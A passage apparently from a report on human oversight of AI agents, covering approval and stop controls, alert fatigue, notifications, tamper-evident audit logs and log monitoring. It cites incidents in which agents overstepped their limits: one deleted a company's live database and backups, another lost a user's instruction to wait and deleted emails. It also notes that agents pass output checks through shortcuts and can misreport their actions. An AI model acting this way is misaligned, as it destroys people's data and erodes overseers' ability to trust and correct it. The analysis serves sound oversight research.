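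But the software outside the model can also fail. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested whether refusing an action prevents it. They selected 100 public workflows built with n8n, a tool for chaining automated steps, and ran each twice with the same material. The person chose Approve in one run and Reject in the other. They intercepted the outgoing requests, so no message reached a real customer.

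Of the 59 workflows that allowed a fair comparison, four carried out the action after the person had chosen Reject. Three of them asked for a decision and then continued without checking the answer. One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production, and one published a post on social media. The fourth workflow did check the answer, but its branch for rejected items recorded their status as "Approved". Changing that word to "Pending" fixed the error.

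All four workflows contained an approval step, so an inspector who checked only for that step would have passed them. Deng and colleagues chose workflows with approval paths they could interpret, so four in 59 is not an estimate of how common the fault is. The four cases do show that the fault exists in workflows people have published for others to use.

The models themselves were more obedient. In 300 separate tests, three models never carried out an action that the person had refused. Most of the trouble came from the software that schedules and resumes their work, and some of it directly affects attempts to stop an agent:

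- **Withdrawing approval.** With the toolkit Agno, a person approved a bank transfer, then sent a message withdrawing it and approving a different one. In all four such cases with each model, the first transfer went through before the software processed the message.
- **Changed circumstances.** Also in Agno, a person approved a transfer on the condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up the money, and the transfer still ran in all four cases with each model.
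- **Resuming after a pause.** With the toolkit CrewAI, half of 672 approved actions never happened after the software paused and resumed. All 672 refused actions stayed blocked.
- **Approving two cancellations together.** With Google's Agent Development Kit, a person approved two cancellations in one combined reply, and only one took place. This happened in all three tasks tested. Sending the approvals separately avoided the problem.

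If the action a person approves is a cancellation, as in the last example, losing the approval lets whatever they meant to stop go ahead. Other lost approvals may seem like a safer kind of error, since nothing happens that the person didn't want.

A stop control can also be too easy to use. Many of the surveyed pilots said that overriding their automation was too difficult, too easy or both. A key that stops an agent with one press is valuable in an emergency, but someone who presses it by accident may lose hours of work.

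### Stopping the agent before the harm

Even a perfect stop control is useless if the overseer reaches it too late. An intervention can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to harm,

where the time to harm starts when the overseer could first have seen the problem.

In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, in nine seconds. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single call to the company's cloud provider removed the database and its backups. The stop button described earlier takes effect between calls, so it could not have stopped the deletion once this call began.

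People need much longer than nine seconds. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 bound for Cali, Colombia, took almost a minute just to notice that their flight computer had turned them nearly 180 degrees off course. The aircraft crashed into high ground. In the consent experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 33 seconds to judge a request that was already in front of them with its consequence explained.

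A timed veto lets the designer set how long the overseer has to stop an action before it can do harm. The 33-second median suggests that a 30-second countdown would be too short for at least half of such decisions, even if the overseer noticed each one instantly. An hour-long countdown would give someone at their desk plenty of time, but it would delay every harmless action by an hour unless the overseer could approve it early.

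When an agent does harm in many small steps, stopping it late still prevents some of the harm. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes one folder every two minutes, and the overseer takes ten minutes to notice, understand and stop it. The overseer loses about five folders but saves the rest. Stop controls are therefore better suited to harm that builds up gradually than to harm from one large action.

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from any study. Suppose an overseer receives a sign of trouble in time in 95% of cases. They pay attention to it 60% of the time, understand it in 70% of the cases they attend to, and then manage to stop the action before the harm in 95% of the cases they understand. The chance of prevention is

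0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 0.38,

or about 38%. Although no single figure is terrible, the overseer fails more often than they succeed. A flawless stop control would raise the result only to 40%, while increasing attention from 60% to 90% would raise it to 57%.

Whether approval works better than watching depends partly on how much attention the overseer gives the prompts. With the same attention (60%) and understanding (70%) as when watching, and refusals that took effect 95% of the time, approval would prevent 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 40%. If approval fatigue reduced attention to 20%, approval would prevent only 13%, and watching would be the better choice.

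Watching compares less well with approval when harm happens quickly. If the overseer could stop only one in ten of the harmful actions they understood, watching would prevent about 4% of harmful actions, while approval would still prevent 40% because the action waits for an answer. Approval also works better when the overseer is away, since the agent cannot proceed without them. Watching can therefore replace approval when harm develops slowly and somebody is there to see it, but not when an agent could do serious damage in one call or overnight.

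### When undoing can stand in for a veto

Undoing helps with the timing problem because it gives the overseer longer to react. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, the overseer has 30 days to notice, understand and act. The other premises still apply, because the overseer has to find out that a file is missing before restoring it.

Undoing an action is as good as vetoing it only if the undo restores everything that matters, takes little effort or money, and happens before anyone has relied on the result. Some common actions meet these conditions much better than others.

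| What the agent did | What a person can undo | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Edited a document that has saved versions | The edit | Little, if nobody has used the new version |
| Deleted a live database that has a separate backup | Most of the loss | Downtime and any data newer than the backup |
| Exposed a password | The access, by changing the password | Whatever someone did with it first |
| Sent an email | Very little | The recipient's knowledge of what it said |
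| Leaked medical records | Almost nothing | Copies that nobody can trace or recall |

The "undo send" button in some email programs is a timed veto, because the program holds the message for a few seconds before sending it. The button therefore doesn't contradict the fourth row.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that the data was eventually recovered, but cautions that some details of the incident came from the agent's own account. The outage still lasted 30 hours, and recovering the data couldn't undo that disruption for the company's customers. A way to undo an agent's mistakes offers little protection if the agent can destroy it. This agent had also deleted the recent backups, using an access token that was more powerful than the company had realised.

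*Regulating AI Agents* raises the broader difficulty that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to. If an agent reorganises a firm's files overnight and the staff work on them all morning, restoring the previous evening's version would also erase the morning's work. The longer the problem goes unnoticed, the more work would be lost by undoing it.

Someone who has explicitly refused an action may object to it even if it does no lasting damage. Deng and colleagues count any refused action that takes effect as a breach, even if someone later reverses it. This is the right rule for testing whether a system obeys refusals, because a successful repair would otherwise hide the failure to obey. Lasting harm matters more for deciding how much protection an action needs.

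In the storage case, the ability to undo the deletion would have been a good substitute. If the agent had moved the photographs to the recycle bin and left them there for a week, the owner would have paid for one more week of storage and had seven days to notice that a site's photographs were missing.

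## Notifications

A recycle bin would have kept the photographs recoverable for a week, but the owner of the surveying firm would have needed a prompt, such as a notification, to look for them.

A notification may arrive before, during or after the action it reports. The agent does not wait for an answer, so even an early notification lets the overseer prevent the action only if they have a stop control and enough time to use it. A late notification can still lead someone to undo the action or keep the agent from repeating it.

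### From delivery to action

A notification is delivered when it reaches the overseer's device, noticed when the overseer registers it, understood when they know what happened and what will follow, and acted on when they do something as a result. Understanding covers the second and third levels of Endsley's model of situation awareness, comprehension and projection.

Software can record whether a notification was delivered, and often whether someone opened it, so these stages are the easiest to count. But someone who opens a message about a deleted folder may still not know that the folder was the only copy. Inaction is just as hard to interpret, because a reader who correctly concludes that a deletion was harmless also does nothing.

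The stages also need different remedies. A louder sound may help an overseer notice a message but not understand it, and clearer wording doesn't help if the overseer's phone is off.

### Why most alerts are false

An alert is a notification that something may be wrong. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, two of them harmful, and an alert system catches 90% of the harmful actions but also fires on 5% of the harmless ones. On an average day it produces

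2 × 0.9 + 998 × 0.05 = 1.8 + 49.9 ≈ 52 alerts,

of which 1.8, or about 3.5%, are real. The system is fairly accurate, but harmless actions are so common that a small error rate among them swamps the real alerts. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, credit Axelsson with formalising this problem, the base-rate fallacy, for computer security.

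| Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Alerts per day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 52 | 3.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 52 | 3.9% |
| 90% | 1% | 12 | 15% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 3 | 64% |

Catching every harmful action hardly changes the share of alerts that are real. Flagging fewer harmless ones changes it a great deal.

An action that triggers an alert in the first row is still about 17 times as likely to be harmful as an average action. Whether that justifies checking the alert depends partly on how long the check takes. If each harmful action would destroy files worth $200, and a check always saved them, checking an alert would be worth about $7 on average. An overseer whose time costs $60 an hour could then justify a two-minute check, which costs $2, but not a ten-minute check, which costs $10. A check is worth less if the alert arrives after the damage. Overseers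 who stop checking may therefore be making a reasonable decision, although they save the time and someone else may bear the loss.

People do not follow this arithmetic exactly. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task while responding to alarms, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The rest tended to answer all of them or none, which makes more sense if nothing distinguishes one alarm from another, because every check is then equally worthwhile. If people still matched when only 3.5% of alerts were real, far below the rates in the experiment, the overseer would look into a real alert about once every 16 days, while the agent did something harmful twice a day.

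### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Alarm fatigue is a loss of responsiveness caused by hearing many alarms that need no action. It resembles approval fatigue, except that work continues when an alarm is ignored.

Hospitals have measured alarm fatigue most thoroughly. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm for 461 patients in five adult intensive care units over 31 days. There were more than 2.5 million, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Trained nurses reviewed 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even true alarms often needed no response. Of the 168 that correctly identified ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat. The paper also describes a patient who died in another hospital after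 several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing.

A study at a children's hospital, *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, tested whether useless alarms slow nurses down. Researchers filmed 36 nurses over 210 hours and timed how long the nurses took to reach or look in on a patient after a potentially critical alarm. They compared these response times with the number of useless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

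| Useless alarms in the previous two hours | Estimated response, intensive care | Estimated response, general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but the sample was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were. Nurses may have been slow partly because they were busy.

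A larger study suggests that nurses can respond slowly on average and still judge alarms well. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) found that nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond and that under 1% of alarms needed action. Nurses responded to those alarms in under one minute on average, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* The hospital concludes that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms mattered. The estimate is rough because only 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action, as HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports. But the study shows that people can ignore most alarms without ignoring the important ones, provided they have some other way to tell them apart.

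### When false alarms do less harm

Air traffic controllers don't rely only on warnings to tell whether two aircraft are getting too close, because they are already watching them. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 such warnings, of which 47% were false. Controllers at sites with more false warnings were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to miss them. They had often acted before the warning came.

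Higher rates of false warnings may still do harm. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) found that 313 of 315 warnings in a West African control system over 11 months were false, mostly because the software mistook one aircraft for two. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 38% said the false warnings reduced their situation awareness, and 27% said they suppressed them. No accidents resulted, perhaps because the controllers had other, more accurate alerts. The system produced only about one warning a day, so people can evidently lose faith in an alert even when it is infrequent.

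Someone overseeing an agent from another room is worse placed than a controller, because the alert may be their only information. Their alerts will probably also resemble those in computer security, where many alerts correctly identify harmless events. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts from a real security centre. Only 0.01% were associated with successful attacks, while 49% had correctly identified an event that turned out to have a legitimate business reason. An alert that an agent has deleted a folder may likewise be accurate but not worth reading, because the user asked for deletions. To avoid such alerts, the system has to compare the deletion with what the user wanted, since detecting deletions more accurately won't help.

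According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts cope with the volume of alerts by suppressing whole classes of them and skimming by severity score. Both practices create blind spots that attackers can exploit. People may also get worse at judging the alerts they do read when real threats are rare. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which some people trained on simulated alerts that were 52% real and others on alerts that were 12% real. When both groups judged a new set, the group trained on 52% real alerts caught more of the real threats and raised fewer false alarms.

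The most direct remedy is to send fewer useless alerts. The review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* cites a hospital study that adjusted the alarm limits for heart and breathing rate by 15%. Useless alarms fell by 43%, with no loss of patient safety.

### Knight Capital's 97 emails

On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault that its computers had been reporting since before the market opened. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

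Knight had written new code for the system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician copied it to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once turned on Power Peg. Power Peg no longer had the counter that tracked when an order was complete, so the eighth server would keep sending orders indefinitely.

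From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the order system and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, Knight's computers turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

Senior staff soon noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring tool did not display that limit, lagged during heavy trading and could not stop the orders. Staff also could not quickly tell where the position came from. At one point they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

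The emails arrived almost an hour and a half before the market opened, but they failed because hardly anyone noticed them. After the opening, people at Knight noticed the problem and had the power to act, but they did not understand it, and their actions made it worse. The SEC concluded that a procedure for using the emails in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses.

The warning in Knight's "Power Peg disabled" email is easier to see in hindsight. The message might even have reassured a reader, since Knight wanted Power Peg disabled. It could only have been a useful warning if someone's job was to ask why a feature unused for nine years was producing errors. Knight also lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so even a reader who grasped the danger might have hesitated.

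### What an interruption costs

Every notification takes attention from whatever the overseer was doing. ScienceAlert cites an estimate that people can take close to 25 minutes to get back on track after a distraction. Recovery can't take that long after every alert, because 52 alerts would then require more than 21 hours, but a message that draws someone into investigating could easily take that much time.

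Good timing can make notifications less disruptive. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises research in which holding notifications until a natural break in a person's task reduced frustration and improved reaction time. It also describes a method for weighing the disruption of interrupting someone now against the downside of telling them later, based on how critical the message is and what the person seems to be attending to.

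Another approach is to deliver messages in batches. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 237 people to receive their phone notifications as usual, in batches or not at all. Those who received three batches a day reported feeling more attentive, more productive and less stressed than those notified as usual. *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, a post about the experiment, acknowledges that the study did not measure learning or memory objectively. The study also concerned ordinary phone notifications, so it doesn't show how well people would catch an agent's mistakes.

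If notifications are sent in batches at 8 a.m., 1 p.m. and 6 p.m., a message about an event at 8:05 a.m. waits almost five hours. That delay is harmless if the agent has moved a file to the recycle bin, but probably too long if it is sending wrong invoices. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same conflict for people who run several agents at once. Grouping the agents' requests reduces interruptions but may delay an urgent decision, while giving one task priority makes the others easy to overlook.

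The prototype Orvlet shows an agent's question at the edge of the screen without taking over the keyboard, and leaves it there until the user reads or dismisses it. This suits questions that can wait. The tasks demonstrated with Orvlet, such as playing music and comparing share prices, could do little damage while a question waits.

### What Claude Code tells its users

Claude Code mostly notifies users when the agent needs something from them. In documentation from October 2025, Anthropic said it sends notifications when the agent needs permission to use a tool and when it has been waiting at least 60 seconds for input. The sample messages were "Claude needs your permission to use Bash" (the tool that runs commands) and "Claude is waiting for your input". A longer list from Anthropic adds notifications for completed sign-ins and forms that the user has to fill in, but none for actions that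 an automated check has blocked. The sample desktop alert given there reads only "Claude Code needs your attention".

The nurses in the first filming study received similar messages. Their phones showed a room number and the word "monitor", so they had to go to the patient to find out what was wrong.

The table compares the main kinds of message. The last two are not on Anthropic's list.

| Message | What the user learns | What they still have to find out |
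|---|---|---|
| Task finished | The agent has stopped | What it did, and whether it was right |
| Input needed | The agent is waiting | What it wants to know |
| Permission needed for a named tool | The general kind of action | The exact command and its effect |
| Action blocked | The agent tried something that a check refused | Whether the refusal was right, and what the agent tried next |
| Files permanently deleted | What the agent did, and how much | Whether the files mattered |

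The first three notifications mainly serve to bring the person back. They do this well because an agent that reports it is waiting really is waiting, so false alarms are rarely a problem. A notification of a blocked action is more informative because it shows that the agent attempted something questionable. Only the last notification describes a change that has already taken effect.

Notifications can also reduce awareness. Anthropic recommends desktop notifications so that users "can switch to other tasks without checking the terminal", the window where the agent's trace appears. A user who follows this advice no longer sees the agent's steps in passing and has to treat silence as a sign that all is well. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) distinguishes trusting an alert's silence from trusting the alert when it sounds. False alarms make people less willing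 to respond to an alert, while missed events make them less willing to rely on its silence. But a user discovers a missed event only by looking, and Claude Code's silence was never meant to show that the agent's actions were harmless. It may not even mean that the agent is still working, because on a Mac without the right system permission, the suggested notification command fails without an error message.

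Users can write hook scripts that send more informative notifications. A hook that runs after a tool succeeds could report every permanent deletion, and one that runs before the tool could announce the deletion or block it. But most people will not write such a script, and those who do must decide beforehand which events should trigger a message.

### The message the owner needed

Most notifications would not have helped the owner of the surveying firm. "Task finished" would have arrived after the photographs were gone. "Input needed" would never have appeared, because the agent found nothing that required input. If the agent had sent a separate message for each deletion, the ones about the photographs would have been hard to spot among accurate reports about real duplicates.

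A useful message would have arrived just before the first permanent deletion and warned, as a good approval prompt would, that the agent had not compared the files' contents. The harness could have triggered it with a simple rule about first permanent deletions and checked its own record to see whether the agent had opened the files. One message would have been enough for the whole night because the mistake was in the agent's method rather than in one particular deletion.

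To prevent the deletions, the notification would have had to arrive while the owner was still awake and had time to press stop. At 1 a.m., it would have lit up the phone while the owner slept and the agent kept deleting. An alert loud enough to wake the owner might have saved the later folders, and perhaps the first one if the harness had added a delay, but the owner would tolerate such alerts only if they were very rare. If the agent had been using the recycle bin, the notification could have waited until morning because the owner could still have restored the files.

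## Audit logs

The owner of the surveying firm woke up to a lower bill, a short report that the duplicates were gone, and a log of 400 tool calls. An audit log does not prevent anything by itself, but it can hold far more detail about a run than any prompt or notification. The owner can learn from the log only if it contains the right facts and somebody reads them.

### What a log should record

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a log with eight fields for each action. The table shows an example entry for the deletion of the photographs, with invented details.

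| Field | What it records | Entry for the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The action the model proposed | Permanently delete one folder |
| Policy evaluation | Which automated rules checked the action, and their verdicts | Deletion allowed |
| Human approval | Who approved it, when, and what the prompt showed them | None |
| Execution | The exact call that ran | The delete call, with the folder's full path |
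| Effects | What changed, or what error came back | 212 files removed |
| Context provenance | The sources the agent had used, and whether it was working on a test system or a live one | Two lists of file names; live account |
| Code provenance | The versions of the agent and its tools | Version numbers |
| Delegation provenance | Which other agent asked for the action, and on what authority | None |

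The sixth field would have helped the owner most, because it shows that the agent had seen only two lists of file names and none of the photographs. The approval field matters when a person did agree, because approving a prompt that read only "delete duplicate folder" is a different mistake from approving one that included a warning that nobody had compared the files.

The log records what the agent proposed but omits the model's reasoning, partly because the reasoning raises privacy concerns and some providers may forbid customers to log it.

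*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed existing records of agents' runs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The records rarely included approvals and never included times, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action.

Shah and Kathrotia also want logs to cover what enters and leaves the model's working text. In one set of tests they cite, conversations condensed by the harness kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction to wait when the harness condensed its conversation. A log of only tool calls would show the deleted emails but not when the instruction disappeared.

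### Completeness and independence from the agent

A log is complete if it contains every action that could matter. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not promise a complete log. Their recorder sits between the agent and its tools, so an action that bypasses it leaves no entry, and a reader may have no way to tell that an entry is missing.

Ordinary work can produce similar gaps. If an agent writes a script that deletes 60 folders and then runs it, a log of tool calls may contain one entry for the script instead of 60 for the deletions. The storage provider's records could fill that gap, since the provider carries out each deletion.

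A log also needs to be independent of the agent's own account, or it will repeat the agent's mistakes. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the harness write every record, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The harness should keep the records where the agent cannot change them, since an agent told to cut a storage bill might delete old logs without intending to hide anything.

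The harness can still copy false information into its records. In the replay study, a single planted line about where some data came from made a simple check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Matching each result to the tool call that produced it fixed this.

Asking the agent afterwards what it did is a poor substitute for a log. Passi and Singh point out that the agent's explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

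### How a hash chain exposes tampering

People may also want to change a log after the event. For example, a company whose agent destroyed a customer's data has a reason to remove the entry. The Agent Flight Recorder uses hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data, to make such changes detectable. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing the data almost always gives a different one.

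The recorder works in four steps:

1. It writes each entry in a strict format, so that the same facts always produce the same data.
2. It includes in each entry the hash of the entry before it. If *H* is the hash function, entry *i* contains *H*(entry *i* − 1).
3. After every 100 entries, it hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. The recorder combines the root *M* of batch *t* with the previous batch's result to get *R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ, *R*ₜ₋₁).
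4. It publishes *R*ₜ on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard for anyone to rewrite.

If someone edits entry 212 to make a permanent deletion look like a move to the recycle bin, the hash of entry 212 changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 213. The culprit could correct that copy, but this would change the hash of entry 213, so every later entry would need correcting too. Someone who controls the computer can recompute all of these hashes, but the fourth step still exposes the edit, because the published hash comes from the original entries and the culprit cannot replace it.

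The published hash doesn't reveal what the agent did. The log's owner can prove that one entry belongs to a batch of 100 by sharing only that entry and about seven hashes, while keeping the contents of the other 99 private.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions. The chain alone exposed 90% of edits and deletions, missing only those that affected the last entry, which has no entry after it. Batching exposed those too. Only publication exposed a fork, in which an operator keeps two internally consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people.

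This protection takes only about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, or roughly 200 kilobytes for the storage agent's entries that night. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 entries on a low-cost blockchain would cost about $2.30 at the fees the paper assumes.

Publishing log batches to a blockchain protects only the entries already published. An attacker who takes over the computer can add false entries from then on and rewrite any batch the recorder has not yet published. According to the paper, a firm that only wants to check its own agent doesn't need a blockchain, because a hash chain on storage that forbids overwriting is enough for internal audits. The paper recommends publication for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral record-keeper.

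### From a stored log to one that somebody reads

The surveying firm's log was accurate, and nobody had tampered with it. The owner could have opened it at any time, but a long log takes effort to understand.

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with five Microsoft developers who had built teams of agents. The developers usually saved all the agents' messages in one text file and read it afterwards, which they found cumbersome. Some messages, such as the output of programs the agents had written, were hard to interpret even on their own.

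In an example from the paper, a team of five agents had to find which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The question came from the easiest level of a test for AI assistants. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words, and got the answer wrong. At 240 words a minute, the log would take half an hour to read. If the storage agent's log had as many words per step, its 400 calls would fill about 32,000 words and take more than two hours to read.

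A searchable log reduces this work. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and compared a plain text search of the logs with a search of their structured fields. When they looked for the automated check that had evaluated a destructive command, the text search returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, and the structured search returned just that one. The researchers chose both the failures and the questions, so an investigator with a real incident would probably gain less from structured search.

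Searching a log also requires knowing what to look for. An owner who was suspicious of the deletions could have listed them all, seen no sign that the agent had opened the files first, and discovered the mistake within minutes. But the agent had reported success, so the owner had no particular reason to look.

A fruit fly experiment that Passi and Singh observed shows why even a specific search can fail. An agent used one fly to represent the whole group and still passed the output check. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

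The agent wrongly skipped a step, and a skipped step leaves no entry in the log. The team recognised the shortcut because they knew the lab's usual method. Someone who didn't know it could have read the whole log without seeing anything wrong. The shortcut mattered even though the answer was close, because the next fly might not be typical.

Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of an agent's output to see the steps behind it. In the fly experiment, clicking on the group average would have led to data from a single fly. This makes the relevant part of the log much easier to find, but the user still has to know that one fly is not enough.

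### Catching up after an interruption

An overseer who returns to a running agent needs to find out what has changed, either by going through everything in order or by looking at a list of changes. *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) compared these approaches in a simulation of naval air defence.

Thirty-five people each watched about 50 aircraft on a map during three 15-minute sessions. They had to report significant changes, such as an unknown aircraft approaching their ship or suddenly descending. The screen went blank five times per session, three times for 30 seconds and twice for two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving. Each person used one of five displays.

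| Display | What it offered after an interruption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | The current map | Slow, with many missed changes |
| Replay | The missed period at 20 times normal speed | Slower than no aid |
| Replay with markers | The same replay, with changed aircraft marked | Fewer misses than no aid |
| Markers only | The current map, with changed aircraft marked | Few misses, but the most errors |
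| Table of changes | The time, aircraft and type of each change | Fastest, with no misses and the fewest errors |

People with the table responded 57% faster than people with no aid. They took about 10 seconds to report each change that had happened during an interruption. People with plain replay took 32 seconds and reported only half of the changes. People with only markers made errors because they could see which aircraft had changed but had to guess how.

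People used plain replay about 30 times per session throughout the experiment, even though it slowed them down. St. John and colleagues attribute this to misplaced faith in realistic displays. An overseer who scrolls through an agent's trace from the beginning may make the same mistake, because reviewing events in order feels thorough.

The table had an important advantage, however, because the experimenters had defined every significant change in advance and the software detected them all. The storage agent's harness had no such definition, and a list of "duplicates removed" would not have helped.

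In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006) tried to improve on replay. Nine students supervised four simulated drones and left the room six times, for about two minutes each time. One group had a timeline with a bookmark for each event, and could click a bookmark to see the map at that moment. A second group could also play back the events between bookmarks, and a third had neither aid.

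Students with an aid detected 90% of the events they had missed, compared with 75% for students without one. The sample was small, so this is only weak evidence that the aids help. The aids made no significant difference to recovery time. The paper reports a significant improvement in simple decisions, but the result (*p* = 0.102) is just above the lenient threshold it set.

The students' comments may be more useful than the statistics. Several found the timeline cluttered. They relied on bookmarks for threats and targets, which affected their mission, and made little use of routine updates about the drones. Scott and colleagues therefore recommend listing only events relevant to the person's goals.

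A list of changes can also slow people down. In *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (2015), Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues gave 62 students a harder naval simulation that also required them to classify aircraft and fire missiles. After a 24-second interruption, students with a table of changes took 2.6 seconds to resume, compared with 2.1 seconds for students without an aid. Those with the table also reported a higher mental load, and they spent only about 5% of the next 40 seconds looking at it.

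This finding contradicts the earlier one less than it seems to. Hodgetts and colleagues ensured that no aircraft became hostile during the interruption, so the table contained less that mattered, and the experiment mainly measured how distracting the table was. That distraction matters to someone who returns to several agents that all need attention, but less to someone who can review one finished run.

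### From two minutes to a whole night

None of these interruptions lasted much more than two minutes. *Measuring the after-effects of disruption on task performance* (2017) found that, in a task that tested situation awareness, the harm did not grow in proportion to the length of the interruption. Researchers therefore can't estimate the effect of an eight-hour absence by scaling up these results.

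Replay would become less practical over eight hours, which would take 24 minutes to watch at 20 times normal speed. A complete list of changes would also become unwieldy. If changes continued at the rate of St. John's longer interruptions, the list would have more than 1,200 entries by morning.

A list for the storage agent could be much shorter, because most of its 400 calls changed nothing. It could leave out the calls that only read information, group the deletions by folder, and put the permanent ones first. Each item could link to its log entries so the owner could check anything surprising.

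The closest evidence on longer absences comes from NASA. In *Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, Patterson and Woods (2001) observed 16 shift changes during a shuttle mission. They found that updates relied heavily on what incoming controllers already knew, and that a missed update could leave a controller unprepared. According to Ohio State News' *Uniting computers, people at mission control*, incoming controllers caught up mostly by talking face to face with those they replaced.

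A conversation lets the newcomer ask about whatever seems odd. An overseer can question an agent in the same way, and this may be the quickest way to find the relevant part of the log. But the answers are the agent's own account, so the overseer has to check the important ones against the log. The owner also lacked the controllers' background knowledge and had never learned how the agent decided to look for duplicates.

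### Reading only a sample

When a log is too long to read, an overseer can check a random sample. If they read a fraction *f* of the actions and *k* of the actions are harmful, the chance that the sample includes at least one harmful action is about

1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*.

The table applies this to a run of 400 actions.

| Harmful actions | Chance of including one in a sample of 40 | Chance of including one in a sample of 200 |
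|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 88% |
| 40 | 99% | Almost 100% |

Sampling therefore tends to reveal mistakes that an agent repeats, but will probably miss a single rare disaster. Whoever reads the sample must also recognise the harmful actions in it. If they recognise only half, the 27% in the table falls to about 14%.

An overseer who reads 100 randomly chosen actions and finds none harmful can be fairly confident that no more than about 3% of all the actions are harmful. In a month with 10,000 actions, that could still mean as many as 300 harmful ones.

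The overseer should read every irreversible action in the log, perhaps three in a run of 400 calls, and sample the rest. The overseer should also read some runs in full, because single entries rarely show that the agent skipped a step or built a file from data it was supposed to withhold.

### Letting software read the log

Software can read every log entry while the agent is still working. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) describes a system in which small AI models and fixed rules compare an agent's log with a written statement of what the agent may do. If something looks wrong, the system prompts the agent to justify its actions and can pause it.

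In 150 test episodes, this system took an average of 11.9 seconds to detect a violation, compared with 21.8 seconds for simpler log monitoring. These figures deserve little weight because the paper is inconsistent. For example, its text puts the false alarm rate below 7%, but its table gives 9%. Even if the 11.9-second average is right, detection at that speed would have come too late to stop the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

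Software has also had difficulty finding the cause of a failure in a log. Shah and Kathrotia cite an early test in which the best of three methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases. Today's models may do much better. But the test used runs already known to have failed, whereas in the storage and fly cases the software would first have had to detect that an apparently successful run had gone wrong.

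Recording what enters and leaves an agent's working text and memory can reveal violations that logs of tool calls alone miss, as Shah and Kathrotia found when they planted faults in 240 simulated runs.

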